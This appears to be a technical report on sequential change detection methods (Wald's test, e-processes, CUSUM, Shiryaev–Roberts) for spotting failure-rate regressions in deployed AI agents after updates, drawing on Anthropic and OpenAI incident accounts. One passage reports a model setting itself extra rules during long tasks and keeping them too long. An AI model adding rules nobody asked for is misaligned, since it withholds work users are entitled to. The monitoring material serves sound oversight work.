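# Detecting regressions in deployed AI agents after model updates with sequential change detection

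## Why agents get worse after updates, and what a monitor has to do

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Businesses use agents for months at a time to write programs or answer customers, and the agent usually changes during that period. Its developer may release a new model, reword the standing instructions, change a default setting or move the model to different servers. Any of these can make the agent fail more often. Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting such a change from results that arrive one after another, soon after it happens and with few false alarms. Abraham Wald and his colleagues at Columbia University developed the idea of testing data as they arrive, without fixing the number of observations beforehand, for industrial quality control during the Second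 World War.

In this report, the harness is everything around the model that shapes the agent's behaviour, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any task), the tools, memory handling and default settings. It also includes the server software that runs the model, since a fault there changes what the agent does. A version is a specific deployed combination of model and harness. An update is any change from one version to another, announced or not. A regression is a rise in the agent's failure rate, or in another measured harm, that an update causes.

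### Two incidents at Anthropic

The fullest public accounts of such regressions come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) traced a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to three changes in the harness.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long spells of thinking had made the program look frozen. Users complained that the agent had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it released a change meant to make it more efficient to resume a session after more than an hour. The software would delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made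 its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, alongside the new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task required more. Coding quality suffered, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March. At first it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. According to Anthropic, this was because the deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle, an unrelated display change hid it from most of the engineers' command-line sessions, and human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests had all missed it. Finding the cause took more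 than a week. Anthropic had also tested the prompt line internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. The regression appeared only during the investigation, when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the medium effort setting, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists the effort setting among three issues that internal evaluations failed to catch. The company judged the loss worth the gain in speed, but its users disagreed. No statistical method can settle such a disagreement, so someone has to state beforehand what failure rate is acceptable.

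The earlier incident began in the servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs on August 5, 2025. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% were misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a user, that user's next requests tended to go to the same server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, so the error affected a much larger share of users than of requests.

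Two more bugs, from deployments on August 25 and 26, overlapped with the routing error. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in a compiler, could make the software drop the most probable next word from consideration. Simon Willison, who writes about language models, quotes a notice in which Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack (the software that runs the model) for lower quality in some Opus 4.1 requests over 56.5 hours. A customer who recorded only the model's name would have had no record of these updates.

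Anthropic deployed the routing fix on September 4, thirty days after the error began. Its status entry *Model output quality* (2025) reported on September 12 that the company had identified the root causes of the quality problems. The delay was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations missed what users were noticing. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations" and had not immediately connected a jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's load-balancing change. Among other remedies, it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

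### Other cases, and a contrast

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the team behind OpenAI's programming agent Codex, describes a similar but less conclusive investigation. Complaints rose around the launch of the model gpt-5-codex on September 15, 2025, but the team's own use and the main product metrics showed no problem. The team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn pieces of software on or off), ran evaluations on each type of hardware and compared versions of the program going back months. It found no single large cause but several small ones: older hardware that performed slightly worse, a loss of accuracy when the software summarised a long conversation several times, and a sampling bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Users' set-ups had also become more complex, with more tools attached, so some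 of the apparent decline may have come from harder tasks. A monitor that records only failures cannot distinguish harder tasks from a worse agent.

Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) relays a September 12, 2026 statement by Tibo, the product lead for Codex, about quality complaints with the model GPT-6 Astra. He said that an optional experiment in managing the model's context could make the agent stop early or reply to old messages, and that it affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some wrongly configured engines had also measurably reduced quality in the small part of the traffic they handled. In addition, some "skills", packaged instructions that people had written for earlier models, triggered too often under the new model or kept it from checking its own work. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit skill descriptions,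 task prompts and the file of standing instructions that coding agents read. Because unchanged instructions can start to do harm when the model changes, a version has to mean the combination of model and harness.

Sometimes the customer cannot know that anything changed. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged undisclosed restrictions that altered some answers on language-model research in the first days of its model Fable 5. The company withdrew them on June 10, 2026, after two days. Anthropic attributed other complaints to over-caution, saying that the model tends to set itself extra rules during long tasks and keep them too long. It had seen this behavior in more than one model, so a complaint about quality does not by itself show a regression.

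Software can detect an outage by counting error messages, without judging the quality of answers. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors at 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026. Anthropic posted its first notice at 17:29, and the incident was over within about two hours. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that on November 27 engineers deployed a fix six minutes after the first public notice of elevated errors. A plausible but wrong answer produces no error message, and one user quoted by InfoQ says that in automated pipelines such a drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream".

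### From complaints to a stream of results

A monitor needs more regular data than complaints provide. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), Yao Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech, proposes recording each completed interaction and reducing it to a score for whatever matters, such as reliability, safety or task success. The monitor can then check whether the deployed system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether one answer is good. In the simplest case, each failed task scores 1 and each successful one scores 0, so the agent's history is a sequence of zeros and ones. When there is no certain answer to score against, a judge (another model or a rule) has to supply the score, and its errors enter the data.

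Users can sometimes collect such data without the developer's help. According to InfoQ's summary, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from reading first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely fit the three causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims.

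In the example used throughout this report, the owner of an agent accepts a 10% failure rate, and a bad update raises it to 20%. Each task is scored without error as a success or a failure, and the tasks are independent, so one failure does not change the chance that the next task fails. The accepted 10% is the baseline for judging new results. The monitor checks for evidence against the null hypothesis, which is that the agent's failure rate is no higher than 10%. An agent that fails 5% of the time also satisfies this hypothesis.

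Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Sticky routing violates it, because failures then come in runs for the same user. Xie argues more generally that users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops, so deployed systems seldom produce the interchangeable observations that textbook methods require. The example still assumes independence because it makes the arithmetic exact.

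### Why an ordinary test fails when someone keeps looking

Suppose the owner collects 100 results and declares a regression if 16 or more are failures. At the accepted rate of 10%, the expected number of failures is 10, with a standard deviation of 3. This test is reasonable for a single decision, because an agent that still fails 10% of its tasks will set off the alarm with a probability of only 4.0%, while an agent whose failure rate has risen to 20% will set it off with a probability of 87%.

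The owner of a deployed agent has to check for regressions every week or every hour. If the owner runs the test once a week on a new batch of 100 tasks, each test has the same 4.0% chance of a false alarm (an alarm when no regression has happened). The probability of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is then 1 − 0.96⁵², or about 88%.

The chance of a false rejection also grows with each look when new results are added to the old ones and the total is tested again. For a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level on normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten, and 25% with twenty. Random variation can push the total past the rejection threshold, and someone who stops there never sees the later data that would have brought it back. The chance grows more slowly than with separate batches because the looks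 share data, but with no limit on the number of looks, a false rejection is certain to happen eventually.

A 5% risk of a false alarm means little for a monitor without an end date unless the period is specified. The usual alternative is the average run length, which is the expected number of tasks until a false alarm when nothing has changed. In the weekly batch test, a false alarm comes after 25 batches on average, so the average run length is about 2,500 tasks. Whether that is tolerable depends on traffic. The monitor would raise a false alarm about every six months for an agent with 100 tasks a week, but four times a day for one with 10,000 tasks a day.

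The other quantity to watch is the detection delay, the number of tasks between a regression and the alarm. If the failure rate jumps to 20% at the start of a batch, the batch test needs 115 tasks on average to raise the alarm. The owner can reduce false alarms by requiring 18 failures instead of 16. This lowers the false-alarm probability per batch to 1.0% and raises the average run length to about 10,000 tasks, but it also increases the average delay from 115 tasks to 137. Every detector trades false alarms against delay, and a good one has a shorter delay for the same false-alarm rate. A weakness of the batch test is that it waits for the hundredth task even if the first thirty have all failed.

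A sequential monitor updates its statistic after every task. In Xie's notation the alarm time is

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b},

where Z₁ to Z_t are the scores so far, W_t is a statistic computed from them and b is the alarm threshold. In words, the alarm comes at the first task at which the statistic exceeds b. A higher b lengthens the average run length and the delay together. Everything else depends on the choice of W_t, which is the business of the detectors themselves. The notation leaves open one matter that counts for a great deal here: it lists every score since the first task, whichever version produced it.

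### Tests before release, and small regressions

Testing before release and monitoring in service serve different needs, and Xie argues that trustworthy deployment requires both. A release test runs the candidate version on a fixed set of tasks to decide whether to release it. The old version can run the same tasks for comparison, and failures don't affect customers. But a release test can miss problems that fall outside its tasks or arise later. Anthropic's tests missed the prompt line because the evaluations were too narrow, and many of its staff were not using the exact public build. Tests before Sonnet 4's release could not have found a routing error that arose later and that a load-balancing change then made worse. A monitor in service uses results from the version customers have, on their actual work, but the failures it detects have already affected someone. Both companies turned to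 an intermediate approach, repeatedly running a fixed set of evaluations on the live system. These results also form a stream that a monitor can analyze.

How long any of these must run depends above all on the size of the regression. For a single test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the usual approximation for the number of tasks is

n ≈ [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

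with p₀ the accepted failure rate and p₁ the rate after the update. The difference between the rates stands squared in the denominator, so a regression half as large needs roughly four times as many tasks. The table applies the formula to the 10% baseline, borrowing the shares of traffic from the routing error and treating them, for simplicity, as shares of tasks. What the misrouted requests did to success rates is not public, so the effects in the middle column are assumptions.

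| Failure rate after the update | What could produce it | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.08% | A fault touches 0.8% of tasks and doubles their failure rate | about 870,000 |
| 10.72% | A fault touches 0.8% of tasks and makes all of them fail | about 11,000 |
| 11.6% | A fault touches 16% of tasks and doubles their failure rate | about 2,300 |
| 13% | The success rate falls by 3 percentage points | about 670 |
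| 20% | The running example | about 70 |

This helps explain why the fault in early August 2025 looked like normal variation. In all but the largest services, a mild fault affecting 0.8% of traffic is too small to see in the overall failure rate, and a better detector would help only a little. Splitting the results by server would help much more, because the failure rate on the misconfigured servers alone would have doubled. The running example is a much larger regression, and a monitor should catch it within about a hundred tasks.

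### The question that an update raises

By the definition above, Claude Code went through at least six updates between March 4 and April 20, 2026, three that did harm and three that undid it. Whether a monitor detects a harmful update depends on which results its statistic includes. If an agent failed 200 of 2,000 tasks under an old version and fails 20 of its first 100 under a new one, the new version's failure rate is 20%. Pooled with the old results, the rate is 10.5%, which hardly anyone would investigate.

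When an agent is updated, its monitor has to decide which past results still count. Discarding them all would lose most of what the owner knows about how often the agent ordinarily fails, and every restart of the test increases the risk of false alarms. Xie writes that when a detector signals a break, old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt under the new regime. That covers what to do after an alarm, but an update comes before any alarm, often on a known date, and most updates do no harm.

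## Choosing the test that runs on the agent's results

The owner needs to choose a statistic before deciding which old results should count toward it. The standard choices all start from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the agent has regressed divided by the probability of that result if it has not. In the running example, a failure has a probability of 0.2 after the regression and 0.1 before it, so its ratio is 2. A success has a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889.

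For independent tasks these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A failure adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the log-evidence and a success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, so one failure outweighs five successes but not six. While the agent fails 10% of its tasks, the log-evidence changes by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.0367 per task. At 20% failures it rises by an average of 0.0444 per task, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two failure rates. This divergence determines how quickly the test detects a regression. At this rate, multiplying the evidence by 20, which adds 3.0 to the log-evidence, takes about 67 tasks.

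### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test decides between two fixed hypotheses, here a failure rate of 10% and one of 20%. After n tasks the log-evidence is

S_n = Σ ln[f₁(x_i)/f₀(x_i)], summed over i = 1, …, n,

where x_i is the result of task i, and f₀ and f₁ give its probability under the two hypotheses. Testing continues while S_n stays between a lower limit a₀ and an upper limit a₁. At the upper limit the owner accepts 20%, and at the lower limit 10%. For a false-alarm probability α and a probability β of missing the regression, Wald's limits are a₁ = ln((1 − β)/α) and a₀ = ln(β/(1 − α)).

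With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56. The test then needs about 43 tasks on average if the agent fails 20% of the time and about 37 if it fails 10%. These averages are approximate because they ignore how far the last result carries the sum past the limit. A test with a fixed number of tasks needs about 70 for the same error rates. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error probabilities needs fewer tasks on average under either hypothesis. This result requires the observations to be independent and identically distributed under both hypotheses (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

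This test suits a trial of a new version, where the owner wants a single verdict. It works poorly as a monitor because it ends once it accepts a failure rate of 10%, and it assumes that the rate was the same from the first task to the last.

### The e-process and Ville's inequality

Without the lower limit, the test never accepts the null hypothesis and can run for as long as the agent is in service. The test then uses an e-process, which measures how strongly the results so far contradict the null hypothesis that the failure rate has never exceeded 10%. The e-process starts at 1, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the owner stops the test.

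The most useful way to build one is as a series of bets. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the product

E_t = (1 + λ₁(x₁ − p₀)) × … × (1 + λ_t(x_t − p₀)),

where x_i is the loss on task i (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), p₀ is the baseline and λ_i is the size of the bet. E_t is the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on failure before each task. The gambler must fix each bet before seeing the result, and λ must lie between 0 and 1/p₀, which is 10 here, so that the wealth cannot become negative. If the agent's true chance of failure is p, the expected factor is 1 + λ(p − 0.1). This is at most 1 whenever p is at most 10%, so no scheme of betting and stopping is profitable on average against an agent that meets the baseline.

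A constant bet of λ = 10/9 multiplies the wealth by 2 after a failure and by 0.889 after a success. These factors are the likelihood ratios of the running example, so S_n is the logarithm of this e-process.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, then

P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

Suppose the owner stops when the e-process reaches 20, or at task n if it hasn't reached 20 by then. The expected value of the e-process at the stopping point is at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected value, which is impossible. This holds for every n, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the owner looks. With the conventional test at the 5% level, the probability of a false alarm had already reached 25% after twenty looks.

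The betting form also requires much less than a full probability model. The losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so a judge can award partial marks. For example, a loss of 0.3 multiplies the evidence by 1 + (10/9) × 0.2 = 1.22. The tasks don't have to be independent either. The chance of failure may vary from task to task and depend on earlier results, as long as it never exceeds 10% given those results. Sticky routing can break this weaker condition, because the chance of failure can exceed 10% right after another failure.

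Developers already use e-processes inside single tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues in which a verifier scores a model's partial work after every step. The e-process is the probability of that sequence of scores among runs that end wrongly, divided by its probability among runs that end correctly. Raising an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α keeps the chance of flagging a correct run at or below α.

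The plain e-process can be very slow to detect a regression that comes late in a long stream of tasks. It combines all results since the first task, so a long run of good results drives it far below 1, and evidence of a later regression must first offset that decline. The worst-case delay that Timans and colleagues derive therefore grows the later the change occurs.

### Page's CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page removed this drawback in 1954. His method compares the null hypothesis with every possible story of the form "the failure rate rose at task k and has stayed up since". Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it in two steps. For a change at task k, the log-evidence is the sum of the steps z_k, …, z_t, where z_i = ln[f₁(x_i)/f₀(x_i)]. Since nobody knows k, the detector takes the largest of these sums, counting the empty sum as zero. All the sums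 gain the same new term when a result arrives, so the maximum obeys a simple rule:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t), with W₀ = 0.

The owner has to store only one number. The test raises an alarm when W_t reaches ln A, where A is a threshold on the same scale as the e-process.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

Instead of picking out the likeliest moment of change, one can add up the evidence for all of them. This gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic,

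R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t), with R₀ = 0,

and an alarm when R_t reaches A. Albert Shiryaev arrived at it by treating the moment of change as random, with a small constant chance at every step. The statistic is the limit as that chance goes to zero. It bears on the same question as the CUSUM, whether the agent has become worse at some point, but it lets several plausible starting points contribute together.

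The table follows ten invented results, in which the agent first completes four tasks and then begins to fail often.

| Task | Result | Log-evidence | E-process | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −0.118 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | success | −0.236 | 0.79 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 3 | success | −0.353 | 0.70 | 0 | 2.38 |
| 4 | success | −0.471 | 0.62 | 0 | 3.01 |
| 5 | failure | 0.222 | 1.25 | 0.693 | 8.01 |
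| 6 | success | 0.104 | 1.11 | 0.575 | 8.01 |
| 7 | failure | 0.797 | 2.22 | 1.269 | 18.0 |
| 8 | success | 0.680 | 1.97 | 1.151 | 16.9 |
| 9 | failure | 1.373 | 3.95 | 1.844 | 35.8 |
| 10 | failure | 2.066 | 7.89 | 2.537 | 73.6 |

After task 10, the CUSUM is 0.471 higher than the log-evidence because the four early successes subtracted that amount from the log-evidence but not from the CUSUM. Four hundred early successes would have lowered the log-evidence by 47 units without changing the CUSUM.

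The value of 73.6 in the last column can't be compared directly with 7.89 because the two are on different scales. If the agent still fails 10% of its tasks, the expected value of R_t is t, because every task adds one new unit of starting evidence. After ten tasks, 73.6 should therefore be compared with 10, and the e-process's value of 7.89 with 1.

### Why a threshold of A gives an average run length of at least A

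Both recursions, as Page and Shiryaev used them, require the exact distribution of the results before and after the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) removes this requirement by replacing the likelihood ratios with e-processes, starting a new one at every task. The sum of these e-processes is a generalised Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and their maximum is a generalised CUSUM. With the betting factors, the sum is R_t = (1 + R_{t−1})(1 + λ(x_t − p₀)), which is no harder to compute than the original.

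Shin and colleagues call a statistic M an e-detector if, as long as nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected value of that time. The sum qualifies because each e-process in it has an expected value of at most 1, and by task t there are t of them. The maximum qualifies because it never exceeds the sum. In the gambling picture, the gambler receives one new unit of money before every task and bets it against the null hypothesis from then on. If nothing has changed, the gambler's total wealth is, on average, at most the money received.

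The guarantee on false alarms follows in one line. Let N be the task at which M first reaches A. Then

E[N] ≥ E[M_N] ≥ A.

The left-hand inequality is the definition of an e-detector, and the right-hand one holds because M is at least A when the alarm is raised. An owner who wants at least 2,500 tasks between false alarms on average can set A = 2,500 without simulations or past data. The guarantee requires only that the chance of failure, given earlier results, stays at or below 10%, so the results don't have to be independent.

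This threshold is very cautious for the CUSUM. Shin and colleagues give an extreme example where every e-process is constantly 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum grows by 1 with each task and reaches A at task A, while the CUSUM maximum stays at 1 and never triggers an alarm. In the running example, standard approximations for large thresholds put the average run length near 1.3A for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic and near 37A for the CUSUM. An owner who is sure of the 10% rate and of independence can therefore use a much lower CUSUM threshold. The next table compares the detectors with the weekly batch test. Its delays assume that the regression arrives when the CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is at zero, or at the start of a batch.

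| Detector | Alarm threshold | Average run length | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 100 tasks | 16 failures | 2,500 | 115 |
| CUSUM, threshold fitted to the 10% rate | A = 70 | about 2,500 | about 80 |
| CUSUM, threshold from the general guarantee | A = 2,500 | about 90,000 | about 160 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold from the general guarantee | A = 2,500 | about 3,200 | about 100 |

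The fitted CUSUM is the fastest, but its threshold is only as reliable as the assumptions used to set it. When those assumptions can't be made, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form, because its sum reaches a given threshold no later than the CUSUM's maximum does. Their example uses the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. With the threshold A set to 1,000 for both, the Shiryaev–Roberts alarm came on March 10, 2015 and the CUSUM alarm on February 6, 2016.

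Adding evidence together also improves on an older method by the statistician Gary Lorden, which starts a new sequential test at every task and raises an alarm as soon as one of them reaches the threshold on its own. The sum can reach the threshold while every individual e-process is still below it, because it combines the evidence from several that began around the time of the regression.

### A bounded chance or a bounded frequency of false alarms

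The e-detector guarantee limits how often false alarms happen, which is weaker than limiting the probability that one ever happens, as Ville's inequality does. For a CUSUM, the wait for a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so with an average run length of 2,500 tasks, the chance of a false alarm within the first 2,500 tasks is about 63%.

No detector can combine the stronger guarantee with a bounded average delay for regressions that come arbitrarily late. Suppose a detector had an average delay of at most D tasks, whenever the regression came. After any regression, it would then raise the alarm within 2D tasks with a probability of at least one half. Each result is at most twice as probable at a 20% failure rate as at 10%, so a sequence of 2D results is at most 2^(2D) times as probable. Even without a regression, every stretch of 2D tasks would therefore bring an alarm with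 a probability of at least ½ × 2^(−2D). However small, this bound is the same for every stretch, so a false alarm is certain if the detector runs forever.

A detector that keeps the chance of any false alarm below α must therefore become harder to trigger as time passes. Shin and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the e-process that starts at task k begins with a weight below 1 and all the weights sum to at most 1. The delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) and α = 5%, the e-process that starts at the regression must grow by a factor of 20k(k + 1), which in the running example takes roughly 275 tasks for a regression at task 100, 380 at task 1,000 and 480 at task 10,000. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) analyses a CUSUM-type test with the same property.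 Its log-scale threshold at task t is ln(ζ(r)t^r/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm, r is a constant above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/k^r over all k.

For a trial of known length, limiting the probability of any false alarm is worth the slower detection, since a single false alarm might block a good version. An agent that runs indefinitely needs a test that limits how often false alarms occur instead. Its owner accepts an occasional false alarm and can then detect a regression in the third year as quickly as one in the first week.

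### How fast a detector can be

No detector has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. One that ignores the data and raises an alarm at task 5,000 has an average run length of 5,000. It will catch a regression at task 4,999 almost at once, but will take 4,900 tasks to catch one at task 100. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging detectors by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay after a change at task ν, given all the results before it, for the ν and earlier results that make this average longest. By this criterion, the best detector with an average run length of at least γ is the one with the smallest worst-case delay.

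Lorden proved that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal as γ grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for every γ. Both results assume that the distributions before and after the change are known, and that the observations are independent and, on each side of the change, identically distributed. These conditions hold by assumption in the running example, so no detector with an average run length of 2,500 can have a worst-case delay much below the fitted CUSUM's 80 tasks. For a real agent, nobody knows beforehand how bad the next regression will be, so the theorem serves only as a benchmark.

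*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, points out that Lorden's measure is pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible results before the change, which for the CUSUM are results that leave it at zero. Moshe Pollak's alternative averages over the earlier results, given only that no alarm has yet occurred. Which measure fits depends partly on how changes come about. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) models the moment of change as random and distinguishes cases where it may depend on the observed history from cases where it cannot. A developer's release date does not depend on one customer's latest results, which favours Pollak's measure. But if an owner replaces the model after a run of failures, the moment of change does depend on the results.

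No detector can have a delay shorter, to leading order as γ grows, than ln γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) extends this limit to cases where the owner knows only that the agent belongs to some acceptable class, such as all agents with a failure rate of at most 10%. The divergence is then measured from the regressed agent to the closest acceptable agent. The paper also constructs a detector that attains the limit for any scores between 0 and 1. For a regression to 20%, the closest acceptable agent fails exactly 10% of the time, so the divergence is still 0.0444. An owner who knew that the old version failed only 4% of the time could test against that rate instead. The divergence would then be 0.176 and the limit about a quarter as long, but the guarantee on false alarms would no longer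 cover an acceptable agent that fails 9% of the time.

The formula is a poor forecast of the delay at ordinary thresholds. For γ = 2,500 it gives 176 tasks, more than twice the fitted CUSUM's delay, because it leaves out constants that still matter at this scale. It is more reliable for estimating how much the delay grows when false alarms become rarer. Making them ten times rarer adds ln 10/0.0444, or about 52 tasks.

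### When the size of the regression is unknown

A CUSUM designed for a rise in the failure rate to 20% may miss a smaller rise almost completely. Its average step at a failure rate q is 0.811q − 0.118, which is positive only if q exceeds 14.5%. After a regression to 13%, the statistic still drifts downwards, so it raises an alarm only after an unlucky run of failures. A CUSUM designed for 13% drifts upwards at that rate, but at a true rate of 20% it gains an average of only 0.025 per task, compared with 0.044 for the CUSUM designed for 20%.

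The simplest remedy is a mixture, in which the owner runs one e-detector for each of several regression sizes, say 13%, 20% and 40%, and raises the alarm when their average reaches A. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the guarantee on the average run length is unchanged. At worst, the other two detectors add almost nothing to the average and one has to reach 3A. For the 20% regression, this adds at most about ln 3/0.0444, or 25 tasks, to the detection delay. Using the largest of the three instead of the average would not in general preserve the guarantee.

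Shin and colleagues compared such mixtures with classical methods on simulated streams whose success rate rose from 50% to 60%. The target average run length was 500, and each setting ran 5,000 times. A CUSUM given the exact new rate had a worst average delay of 91 observations. The generalised likelihood ratio method, which re-estimates the new rate for every possible starting point, had a worst average delay of 124 and took far more computation. The Shiryaev–Roberts mixture was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and used the general threshold of 500. It still performed well, and it detected late changes faster than the CUSUM. All the data were independent, which is the most favourable case for the classical methods.

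The other remedy is to let the bet follow the data. Timans and colleagues set each bet from the mean m and variance v of the earlier losses,

λ = (m − p₀)/(v + (m − p₀)²),

cut off at 0 below and at 1/(2p₀) above. When the earlier results average 20% failures, this gives λ = 0.1/(0.16 + 0.01) = 0.59. The ideal bet would be 1.11, but the log-evidence still grows at 82% of the best possible rate. When the average is at or below the baseline the bet is zero, and the evidence stays where it is. Since each bet uses only earlier results, Ville's inequality still applies.

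The experiments used image classifiers, not agents, with an accepted error rate of 10% and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%. In one experiment, unfamiliar images became steadily more common over 1,500 steps. A plain running average of the errors followed the true error rate closely but raised too many false alarms. Of the tests that stayed within the false-alarm limit, the betting test tracked the true error rate most closely, although it was slower than the running average.

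The Shiryaev–Roberts mixture is the safest default when an agent's next regression could be of any size, because its threshold needs no past data and its guarantee holds even if the failure rate varies. An owner who has a long, stable record and wants to catch one particular regression can detect it perhaps 20 tasks sooner by fitting a CUSUM to that record, but the fit holds only while the record still describes the deployed agent.

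## How evidence from the old version delays detection

The agent in the earlier example failed 200 of its 2,000 tasks under the old version and 20 of its first 100 under the new one. An e-process that starts at the update reaches about 85 after those 100 tasks, well above an alarm threshold of 20. An e-process that has run since the old version's first task is at about 10⁻³⁰. Both make the same bets on the same 100 new results, so the difference comes entirely from carried evidence, meaning results of the old version that remain in the monitor's statistic after an update.

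### The deficit that good results leave behind

With the running example's average steps of −0.0367 per task at 10% failures and +0.0444 at 20%, N healthy tasks leave the log-evidence about 0.0367N below its starting point of zero. After a regression it has to make up this deficit and then gain another ln 20 = 3.0 to reach the threshold, so the expected delay is about

D(N) = (3.0 + 0.0367N)/0.0444 ≈ 67 + 0.83N.

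Each healthy task under the old version therefore adds about 0.83 tasks to the delay. This first-order estimate uses average steps and ignores both chance and how far the last result carries the sum past the threshold. The delay varies a good deal by chance. After 1,000 healthy tasks, it averages about 894 tasks, with a standard deviation of about 280.

The table applies the same arithmetic to old versions of different quality. In every case the new version fails 20% of its tasks, and the bets are the ones suited to a rise from 10% to 20%.

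| Old tasks in the statistic | Delay if the old version failed 10% | Delay if it failed 5% | Delay if it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 100 | 150 | 240 | 330 |
| 1,000 | 894 | 1,810 | 2,720 |
| 5,000 | 4,200 | 8,760 | 13,330 |

Detection takes longer when the old version performed better. The test compares every result with the 10% baseline, so an agent that fails only 5% of the time builds up a deficit about twice as fast as one that fails 10% of the time. The alarm is therefore slowest for an owner whose agent has worked very well for a year, who also has the most to lose from a bad update.

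A severe regression shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. If the new version failed every task, a fresh e-process would cross the threshold at the fifth failure, whereas one that had already processed 1,000 healthy tasks would cross at the 58th.

The chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% throughout, so an owner who checks only for false alarms will find nothing wrong with the monitor.

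### The published bound and the size of the bet

To derive their bound on the delay of the betting test, Timans and colleagues split the evidence into the part from before the change and the part from after it, then ask how long the second part takes to offset the first. For failure rates, with a constant bet λ, their argument gives

delay ≈ ln(1/α)/(λ(p₁ − p₀)) + T(p₀ − q)/(p₁ − p₀),

where T is the number of tasks before the change, q is the old version's failure rate, p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the new failure rate. In the worst case the old version never failed, so q is zero and the second term equals T in the running example, one task of delay for each old task.

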